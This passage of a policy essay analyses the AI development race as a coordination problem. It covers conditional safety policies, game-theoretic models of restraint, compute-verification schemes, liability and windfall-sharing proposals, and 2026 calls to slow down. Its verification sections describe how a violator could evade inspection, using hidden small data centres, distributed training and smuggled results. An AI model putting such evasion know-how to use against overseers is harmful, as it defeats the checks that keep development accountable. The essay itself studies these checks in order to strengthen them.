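A newcomer also gives existing developers one more competitor to outrun, which raises the danger in the models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita and their colleagues. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 per cent without the newcomer. If nobody else would have done the same work, the newcomer would add 5 percentage points by speeding up the field. The table shows how much of the total danger the newcomer's safety work would have to remove to leave the world no worse off.

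| Share of the speed-up that would have happened anyway | Danger before counting the newcomer's safety work | Share of that danger its safety work must remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Half | 22.5 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Four fifths | 21 per cent | 5 per cent |
| All | 20 per cent | None |

But replacement applies to the benefits too, a point often forgotten by people who use it to excuse the harm. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on safety at OpenAI and might have continued that work there. If a third of the newcomer's safety benefit would have happened without it, the 20 per cent in the first row becomes 30.

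### Evidence that newcomers sped up the field

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives some evidence on both sides. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude that spring and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released a comparable product within the year, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the public arrival of such chatbots by months at most, which supports premise 1. But Google had also built a capable chatbot and held it back until after ChatGPT appeared. Without OpenAI, which was itself a newcomer founded to make AI safer, the public might have waited longer.

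Safety research has made AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed that they could train an AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They wanted to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn a program that only continued text into the helpful assistant that made ChatGPT popular.

Anthropic's own effect on the pace of AI development is harder to isolate. It introduced Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software from a programmer's command line, in February 2025. OpenAI followed with a similar tool in April and Google in June. The order suggests that Anthropic put pressure on the other two, but all three had been working for years on AI that writes code, and the short gaps suggest that the others would soon have released similar tools anyway.

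### Evidence that they improved safety

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have one.

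Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that the similarity between companies' frameworks does not prove that Anthropic's led to the others, since all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. The British government, for example, had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Anthropic probably influenced the form of the other frameworks, because its policy came first and the later ones also tie safeguards to danger thresholds. It is unclear whether the frameworks made companies more careful. Five months after publishing its own, OpenAI reportedly spent only a week testing GPT-4o.

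Anthropic had hoped that other companies would adopt policies like its own, and that these would become industry standards or shape the law. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it concluded that some parts of this plan "have played out as we hoped, but others have not", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The rewrite also changed what Anthropic promised to do if its rivals were less careful.

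### What the safety policies promise if rivals are careless

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy tied each level of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if any other developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Its reasoning, which is the excuse Glover tested in his bean example, was that its own addition to the risk would then be small.

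In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the unilateral promise altogether. PC Gamer reported that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do in any case, such as publishing reports on its models' risks, from recommendations it will not commit to following alone.

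The policy still contains two promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it accompanies a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because AI is automating the research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
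- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

The first promise commits Anthropic to using a lead to improve safety. It will seldom apply if American companies stay within a few months of each other. Neither promise covers the situation central to the defensive argument, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too.

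In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, criticized the clause (Fortune, 2025).

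OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some of its measures would protect society only if all relevant developers took them. It added that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

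| Company and date of text | If a rival is less careful | If the company can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No promise to delay | No promise to delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May loosen its requirements, within limits | Requirements stay in force |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May not adopt some measures | Not specified |

The last column matters because companies know little about each other's precautions. OpenAI's clause requires evidence before the company can loosen its rules, so uncertainty favours caution. Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only once it has evidence, so uncertainty leaves it freer to continue.

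### How everyone can relax together

Conditional safety promises can reinforce each other, but they can also weaken together. Suppose four companies each rate 8 out of 10 for safeguards, and each has promised to stay just above its least careful rival. If a newcomer releases a dangerous model with a rating of 3, all four may drop to about 4 without breaking their promises, even though none of them wanted to be the first to lower its safeguards.

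The collapse can even start by mistake. If each of five companies had an independent 10 per cent chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival had weakened its safeguards, there would be a 41 per cent chance each year that at least one made this mistake. Once that company relaxed its own safeguards, the others would have a real reason to relax theirs.

OpenAI's requirement that an adjustment not meaningfully increase the overall risk partially protects against this. But if five companies each add 1 percentage point to a 20 per cent risk, and each considers its own addition too small to matter, the total rises to 25 per cent.

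Anthropic replies that an unconditional promise would only take careful developers out of the race. If one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. This is plausible for a long pause, because customers and staff would gradually leave as its models fell behind. It is less convincing for a pause of a few months, during which the company would still have its existing models, researchers and income.

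The reply also leaves out how a promise affects other people's expectations. Many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic feared pausing while careless rivals went ahead, but by its account this had not yet happened when it withdrew the promise, so it did not yet know whether rivals would respond to a pause.

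Companies have since shown some restraint without a binding promise. Besides Anthropic's delays, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. In mid-August, it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. These decisions suggest that companies can sometimes delay despite competition. But a company can end a voluntary delay at any time, so its rivals cannot safely plan around it. That matters because, in Armstrong's model, one team's caution does little good unless its rival trusts it enough to become more careful too.

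## What would make mutual restraint stable

Rivals can't easily rely on each other's voluntary delays, and premise 5 is that they can't trust a formal agreement either. But an agreement can work without trust if each side can see what the other is doing and expects to lose by cheating.

### Cheating when the players meet again

In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats has nothing to fear afterwards. If the same players meet again, each can threaten to punish cheating in later rounds. Suppose the two states in the weapon example face the same choice every year. Each restrains until the other builds, and from then on builds for ever, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. A state that cheats gets 2 in the first year instead of 0, but −3 in every later year. If *δ* is the weight it gives each year's payoff relative to the year before, cheating is worth

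2 − 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

This is negative when *δ* is above 0.4. A moderately patient state will therefore restrain itself, even though building is the dominant strategy in any single year.

The threat of punishment stops working if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both cheat. Cooperating in the round before can't secure cooperation in the last one, so they cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A race to AGI has a final round, after which the winner may be beyond punishment. Cooperation is easier to sustain because nobody knows when that round will come.

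### RAND's repeated game

Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model to cover this uncertainty. The two countries now choose their pace anew in each round. AGI may then arrive, which ends the game with the payoffs of the one-shot version. If it doesn't, both countries collect income from ordinary AI and play again. The condition for cooperation again uses *A* and *B* (the payoffs for reaching AGI first and second), *x* (a cautious country's chance of beating an accelerating one) and *c* (the cost to each country if AGI arrives while either is accelerating). It adds these quantities:

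- *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round.
- *C* is each country's income in a round when both are cautious, and *D* is its income when both accelerate.
- *F* is the income of a country that accelerates alone.

Suppose both countries are cautious, but any cheating makes both accelerate permanently. Rearranged, the RAND condition for neither to cheat is

*c* + *p*²(*C* − *D*)/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *C*)

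The left side is what a cheat loses: the added danger, plus the later income that a permanent race destroys. The right side is what it gains in the one round before its rival reacts. The cheat has better odds of winning if AGI arrives in that round, and earns some extra income if it doesn't.

The table uses the numbers that made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma (*A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.3, *c* = 1), with *C* = 1 and *F* = 1.5.

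| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Income when both race, *D* | Loss from cheating | Gain from cheating | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.5 | 5.05 | 0.61 | Holds |
| 80 per cent | 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.38 | Fails |
| 10 per cent | 1.2 | −0.62 | 0.61 | Fails |

In the second row, AGI will probably arrive before the rival can retaliate. With these payoffs, restraint fails once the chance of AGI in a round exceeds 59 per cent. If coming second meant subjugation (*B* = −10), restraint would fail above 33 per cent, so premise 2 makes defeat more frightening and agreements more fragile.

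In the third row, retaliation doesn't work as a punishment because both countries earn more from racing. More rounds only add to the income they would give up by restraining. Whether *C* exceeds *D* for real AI developers is unclear. Faster progress brings in customers, but when everyone speeds up, companies also spend more on chips and undercut each other's prices. The model also assumes AGI is equally likely to arrive whatever the countries do. If racing brought it sooner, a country that cheated would be more likely to win before its rival could react.

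### What verification has to achieve

The condition assumes that a country notices cheating after one round. If detection takes longer, the cheating country has extra income and better odds for longer. With the values in the first row of the table, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least seven rounds.

In a stag hunt, detection alone can be enough to sustain restraint, because each country needs only assurance that its rival is cautious. In a prisoner's dilemma, detection must also lead to a penalty that takes effect before AGI arrives. When RAND's one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, a country facing a cautious rival gets 6.6 from accelerating and 6 from caution, so the expected penalty has to be more than 0.6. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty itself has to exceed 1.2, and if they catch a tenth, it has to exceed 6.

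How quickly companies must learn that a rival has stopped depends on the danger and on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* model, suppose the hazard of disaster is 12 per cent a year, companies discount future profits by 6 per cent a year, and a year's progress raises a company's profits by 10 per cent and lowers its rival's by 5 per cent. Under their formulas, endless racing is then an equilibrium only if a company takes at least about 12 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. This assumes that each knows the other is rational. When companies are moderately unsure of that, learning somewhat faster can make matters worse, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first.

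Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects monitoring to calm a race early on and destabilise it near the end. A leader can take its time if it learns that its rival is years from deployment, but a laggard that learns the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe AI. But inspectors may not be able to tell how close either side is to deployment. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that chips, computing power and data centres alone probably do not predict this accurately.

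### What inspectors can check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide inspectors' work into tracking new chips, monitoring known ones and finding hidden ones.

Tracking new chips is fairly easy. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

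Monitoring known chips is harder, because a data centre's owner will want to keep its models and its customers' data secret. Cameras can show whether anyone has moved or altered the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that measurements as simple as power draw may help distinguish training a model from running one for users. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that the owner commit itself to records of everything its chips computed, and that inspectors check a random sample. If 1 per cent of the records were false, a check of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one.

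An owner could still leave some work out of the records and smuggle out the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a device to prevent this. Splitters on the optical cables let inspectors monitor the data that enters and leaves, and a gateway removes signals hidden in, for example, the timing of messages. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. By the paper's estimate, a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

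Nobody has yet installed such a system across a country's data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, estimates that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Until then, a complete halt would be easier to check than a slowdown, since inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power much more easily than they can judge what its chips are computing.

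The inspectors would probably come from the rival country. Uppsala University (2026) reports that bilateral arms-control treaties have relied on the parties to inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. Mutual inspection gives each government evidence it can believe, but it also lets a competitor's experts into the industry's most secret buildings.

### What inspectors could miss

Hidden chips are much harder to find in smaller facilities. The table measures facility size in H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022 that researchers use as a common unit. The details come mainly from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the power figure for the largest facility comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

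| Size in H100s | Power | How noticeable it is |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment is unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in the sample. Nobody had tried to disguise those buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

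Sales records narrow the search for hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. They also warn that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities than public researchers can, so the size of the smallest detectable facility is unknown.

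Data centres will become harder to detect by satellite as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the work a chip does per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a facility equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need only about 12 megawatts in five years, close to the size at which satellites start to miss data centres.

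A violator could also spread its chips over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers thousands of chips in clusters that are each too small to need reporting. MIRI proposes limiting connections between unmonitored clusters to 25 gigabits a second. Sending a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) over such a link once would take about 11 minutes, at two bytes per parameter. That delay would cripple ordinary training, in which chips exchange data constantly, but would be much less of a problem for methods that exchange it rarely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that checks on AI chips would no longer be enough if training ever worked well on thousands of ordinary consumer devices.

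Ideas are the hardest thing to inspect. A better training method may fit in a few pages and need only a small cluster to test. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. If that continued, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about 27 months. A ban on some research would slow this down, but inspectors would have to enforce it through interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Permitted chips are also a loophole, because a model that answers customers' questions can also work on its owner's research.

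### Detection time and breakout time

An agreement can survive imperfect inspection if inspectors usually catch a violator before the violation becomes decisive. Diplomats used this reasoning in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. They called that interval the breakout time.

Breaking an AI agreement could be very quick. Proposed limits on the total computation used to train a model range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum, a hidden facility would reach them in these times:

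| Training limit | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 10 months |

Inspectors could not reliably catch a violation that takes three days, but a model just over a strict limit would not be a superintelligence. The breakout that matters to premise 2 would take much longer. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The group thinks a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

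That estimate depends partly on how progress scales with computing power, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that when the agreement begins, the whole industry is one year of full-speed work away from superintelligence. If progress were proportional to computing power, a project with 1.5 per cent of the industry's total would need 67 years. If progress rose only with the square root of computing power, because extra chips add less and less, it would need about eight. The table assumes the square-root relationship and uses two invented figures for the inspectors' chance of finding the project each year.

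| Share of computing power hidden | Breakout time | Chance of staying hidden that long, if inspectors have a 20 per cent chance a year | If they have a 50 per cent chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent | 8.2 years | 16 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3.2 years | 49 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 2 years | 64 per cent | 25 per cent |

On these assumptions, an early and thorough count of chips makes a large difference, because even mediocre inspectors would probably find a small project in time. The calculation leaves out better algorithms, which would shorten every breakout time. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that the deal will be useful for only a decade or two, partly for this reason.

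A country could also expel the inspectors and use its registered chips openly. Other countries would know at once but might have little time to respond. By the same calculation, the United States, with its 16-fold lead in computing power, could break out in about a year, while China would need about four. China would therefore have good reason to demand more than inspections, such as a way to disable American chips. Several proposals include kill switches, though each government would worry about who controlled them.

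Governments have to decide how much uncertainty about compliance they can accept. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. As War on the Rocks recounts, the treaty of 1963 left out underground tests. An AI treaty could similarly limit huge training runs and leave small-scale research alone, but the 1963 exemption allowed underground testing to continue for decades.

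Verification worked well for long-range nuclear weapons. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and Russia cut their arsenals on schedule while inspecting each other's bases. But the Soviet Union evaded the biological weapons ban, which had no inspections, by using laboratories that passed for civilian ones. Big data centres are hard to hide, as missile silos are, but small clusters and research on algorithms could be hidden as those laboratories were. Even good verification did not make nuclear limits permanent. Russia suspended its participation in START's successor in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

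### Making unsafe deployment expensive

Governments could change what a developer gains by winning, rather than rely only on inspection. In Tan's "suicide region", developers deploy AI at an expected loss because both sides would lose the same amount, *D*, in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. A liability that only the deploying side pays would break this symmetry. To close the region in Tan's model, the liability must be at least 2*D*, because a catastrophe harms two players.

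In the earlier example, deployment subtracts 4 from the payoff, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe subtracts 100 from each side's payoff. The two sides' combined payoff rises only if the AI is worth more than 55.

| Liability for an unsafe AI | A developer deploys if the AI is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 60 | 20 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 200 | 55 |

Nobody could collect a penalty after human extinction, so Tan would have developers deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. But a smaller deposit still helps, and the full amount might be affordable for disasters that society would survive, such as a power grid failure.

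Liability also doesn't reduce what a developer stands to gain by winning, so one that expects to dominate the world may consider a forfeited deposit a reasonable price. Even at a liability of 200, a developer whose AI is worth 60 still deploys, because it expects to lose 16 by deploying but would lose 20 by letting its rival go first.

### Sharing the winner's gains

Sharing the prize weakens the fear of coming second. In Tan's model, the suicide region closes when the follower receives at least this share of the AI's value:

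*S*\* = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)

Here *π* is the chance that the AI is safe and *I* is the cost of deployment. In the example, the share is 20/44, or 45 per cent. If a catastrophe cost 1,000, the share would be 49.5 per cent. Sharing on this scale ensures that a developer no longer deploys at a loss to itself, which liability could not guarantee. But the required share is very large, and developers would have to agree to it before they knew who would win.

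An older proposal would send the money to other people. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to donate much of any extraordinarily large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a clause to Armstrong's model, in which enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. If the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize, enmity is multiplied by

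(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τw*)

where *w* measures how much the companies dislike the donations. It is 0 if they value a donation as much as winning the money themselves, and 1 if they consider it as bad as a disaster.

Without a clause, two companies with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1 that don't know their capabilities have an even chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 each. If *w* is 0.2 and they pledge to give away 56 per cent of the prize, enmity falls to about 0.5. Both then take full precautions, and their expected payoff rises to about 0.67 each.

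A company might still hope to benefit from its rivals' pledges without making its own. To prevent this, Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. They find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

Enforcing the promise is harder, since a company rich enough to owe the money may also be powerful enough to ignore the courts. The problem is worse between states, because no court could compel a victorious government to share anything. Such a government could share medicines or tax revenue, but it could hardly share military dominance. The AI Futures Project's plan is meant to avoid a final prize. The United States and China would raise a common limit on AI capabilities at the same time and give everyone access to the resulting models, so neither would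 have to rely on the other's generosity after losing.

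## Offers to slow down if others do

Since 2023, developers and governments have repeatedly said they would slow down if others did, or that they want the means to do so. These offers test premise 5, that no side can trust an agreement on restraint, in practice. So far, nobody has signed anything that obliges them to slow down.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a verifiable pause that included every important developer, but did not explain how to verify it. If the companies could not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium.

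No leading developer paused, and no government stepped in. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so a promise to wait six months would have required little of the company. Musk signed the letter in the same month he incorporated xAI.

Most of the signatories had no frontier models to stop training. In 2026 the calls came from people who did.

### Calls from inside the companies

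On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026) ("US Media: Wanting to Slow Down but Afraid of Being Overtaken, American AI Companies Face a 'Prisoner's Dilemma'"). Five days later Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. The release was consistent with the call because Anthropic had not offered to pause alone.

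On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later passed 1,300, according to Willison. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to word it and that he had discussed controlling the pace of AI with White House officials.

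The signatories said competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case one ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Signing therefore did not commit anyone to act differently. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the moment a historic tipping point.

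On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten, Hindustan Times reported. Joe Benton, who had also left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that his former colleagues felt trapped, because less conscientious companies would take their companies' place if they stopped, and they might help cause enormous harm if they went on. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* ("Another Alarm Signal about Artificial Intelligence") quotes his post.

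### Amodei's three steps

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
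3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Altman promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Musk replied "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Musk's version, the race would continue because companies would keep building more capable models and using them internally. Rivals would also find it harder to see each other's progress.

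OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). It also halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and later postponed its next training run.

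Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models within minutes of each other. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Anthropic's Dianne Penn said, according to Freedom Bunker. METR was at Anthropic when the essay appeared and found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

A promise to go slower would also be hard to check. METR's estimate of that speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so if Anthropic had cut its pace by a quarter, from 2 times the old rate to 1.5, the new figure would still have been well inside the range.

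Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. That is longer than the American lead over China, so the first two steps cannot gain that much time unless something also slows China. He relies partly on export controls to do this, and would keep them while seeking cooperation.

### The accord and the November proposals

President Trump dismissed the essay, but on 29 September he presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by the heads or presidents of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino describes its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that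 the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audits. A signatory may therefore never learn whether its rivals passed.

On 30 November, Amodei went further and outlined a law that would require risk assessments before large training runs and let public agencies or licensed testers block unsafe models. It would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

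A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safeguards improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

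To measure capability, OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 25 per cent would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. The company did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to violators, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI Proposes Limiting How Far AI Can Surpass People"). Pachocki, who had raised the idea a week earlier, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

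On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that companies could easily game the measure, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. Similarly, after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the great navies began competing in large cruisers instead. Even so, within a week two rivals had agreed to disclose commercially sensitive numbers, which is more than the accord requires.

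### What governments have offered

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree that people must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027. The United States and China belong to the G20, so the compact could include the two countries that matter most. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding.

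In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI, but none of the Chinese statements described earlier contains an offer to slow down in return for American restraint. China objects to export controls, so it would probably see Amodei's third step, which keeps them, as a request to stay behind.

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on small things that don't require either country to give up anything it wants. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Amodei welcomes recent American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

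| Proposal | Who must act | When it applies | How others could check | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI laboratories, otherwise governments | Immediately, for at least six months | No method given | No leading developer paused |
| Anthropic's call, June 2026 | Developers and governments worldwide | Once a joint mechanism exists | Through that mechanism | No mechanism yet |
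| Petition, July 2026 | US government, with other countries | If a slowdown becomes necessary | With tools still to be developed | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Amodei's first step, September | Each leading company | Immediately | Outside evaluators | Anthropic has started, OpenAI has promised to |
| Amodei's second and third steps | Companies and governments together | Once they agree | Evaluators, and verification between states | No agreement |
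| White House accord, September | Six companies | Since signing | Auditors, with no duty to publish | No limit on speed |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | US Congress | Before large training runs and the use of new models in research | Public or licensed testers | Anthropic observes a shorter wait |
| OpenAI's limits, November | Leading developers | When a model reaches a threshold | No verifier named | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to disclose figures |
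| Manchester Compact, November | Governments | From 2027, if they agree | Independent checks, not yet defined | Not yet negotiated |

### Competition law

American companies can legally slow down on their own, but they could break the law by agreeing to do so together. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits.

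Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Justice Department had earlier sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled in 1969. The carmakers' alleged pact harmed the public, whereas an AI slowdown would be meant to protect it, but in both cases rivals would be deciding together how fast to develop a technology.

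Amodei therefore wants an antitrust waiver. Gan notes that the Justice Department already treats some joint research and standard-setting more leniently, weighing their benefits against their harms. Gan would treat limits on the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output, but warns that the model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless. Even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise legal concerns.

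The US government could remove the obstacle posed by competition law. In 2020 it used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate their response to covid without breaking that law. If Congress itself limited the pace of AI development, companies would not need a waiver, because they would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with competitors.

### Companies outside the agreement

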